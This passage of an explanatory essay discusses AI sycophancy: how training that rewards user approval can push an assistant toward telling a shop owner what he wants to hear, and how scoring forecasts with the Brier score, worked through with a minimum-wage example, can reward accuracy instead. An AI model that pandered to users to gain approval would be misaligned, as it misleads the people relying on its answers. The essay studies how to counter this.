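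A developer could instead have the assistant decline to give opinions on those topics, so that it takes no position that could be rewarded with approval. This is reasonable if the assistant declines for everyone, but the owner then gets no second opinion.

### Rewarding results over agreeable answers

Pandering is riskier for a politician when the results of a decision appear quickly, because voters can punish a popular decision that went wrong. A developer can reproduce this check for an AI system where an answer key exists or a forecast can be scored later. Under the Brier score, a common scoring rule, the penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

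Suppose the evidence implies a 30 percent chance that the minimum-wage rise will reduce shop jobs, and the owner would like to hear 90 percent. The average penalties are:

saying 30 percent: 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

saying 90 percent: 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57

Agreeing with the user lowers the accuracy reward by 0.36 on average. If the developer also rewards approval, and agreement raises that reward by more than 0.36, training will still favour the agreeable answer. A reward for accuracy is therefore enough only if it outweighs the reward for pleasing the user.

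There is little direct evidence that rewarding results reduces pandering. Timoneda found that most systems held firm on climate change, and a further test on vaccine safety had similar findings. When users pressed for a direct answer about the climate, the systems moved toward the scientific consensus. Grok moved furthest, by 0.85 points each time users pressed. Training that rewarded correct answers could explain this pattern, but the systems could also have learned the consensus from their training text or from developers' rules.

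Results often come too late to be useful, and some never come. If the town rejects the rise, nobody will learn how it would have affected jobs. A developer could train on earlier rises in other towns, but only on those whose outcomes were not already in the model's training data. Scoring probabilities at least avoids the problem Fox and Van Weelden found in judging officials by whether they were right, since a forecaster who gives a flood a 30 percent chance receives only a small penalty when the river stays low.

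Developers can't score answers to questions of value against an outcome. The assistant could still give the owner and the worker the same forecast of pay and hours, which developers can eventually check, and let each of them decide how much the lost hours matter.
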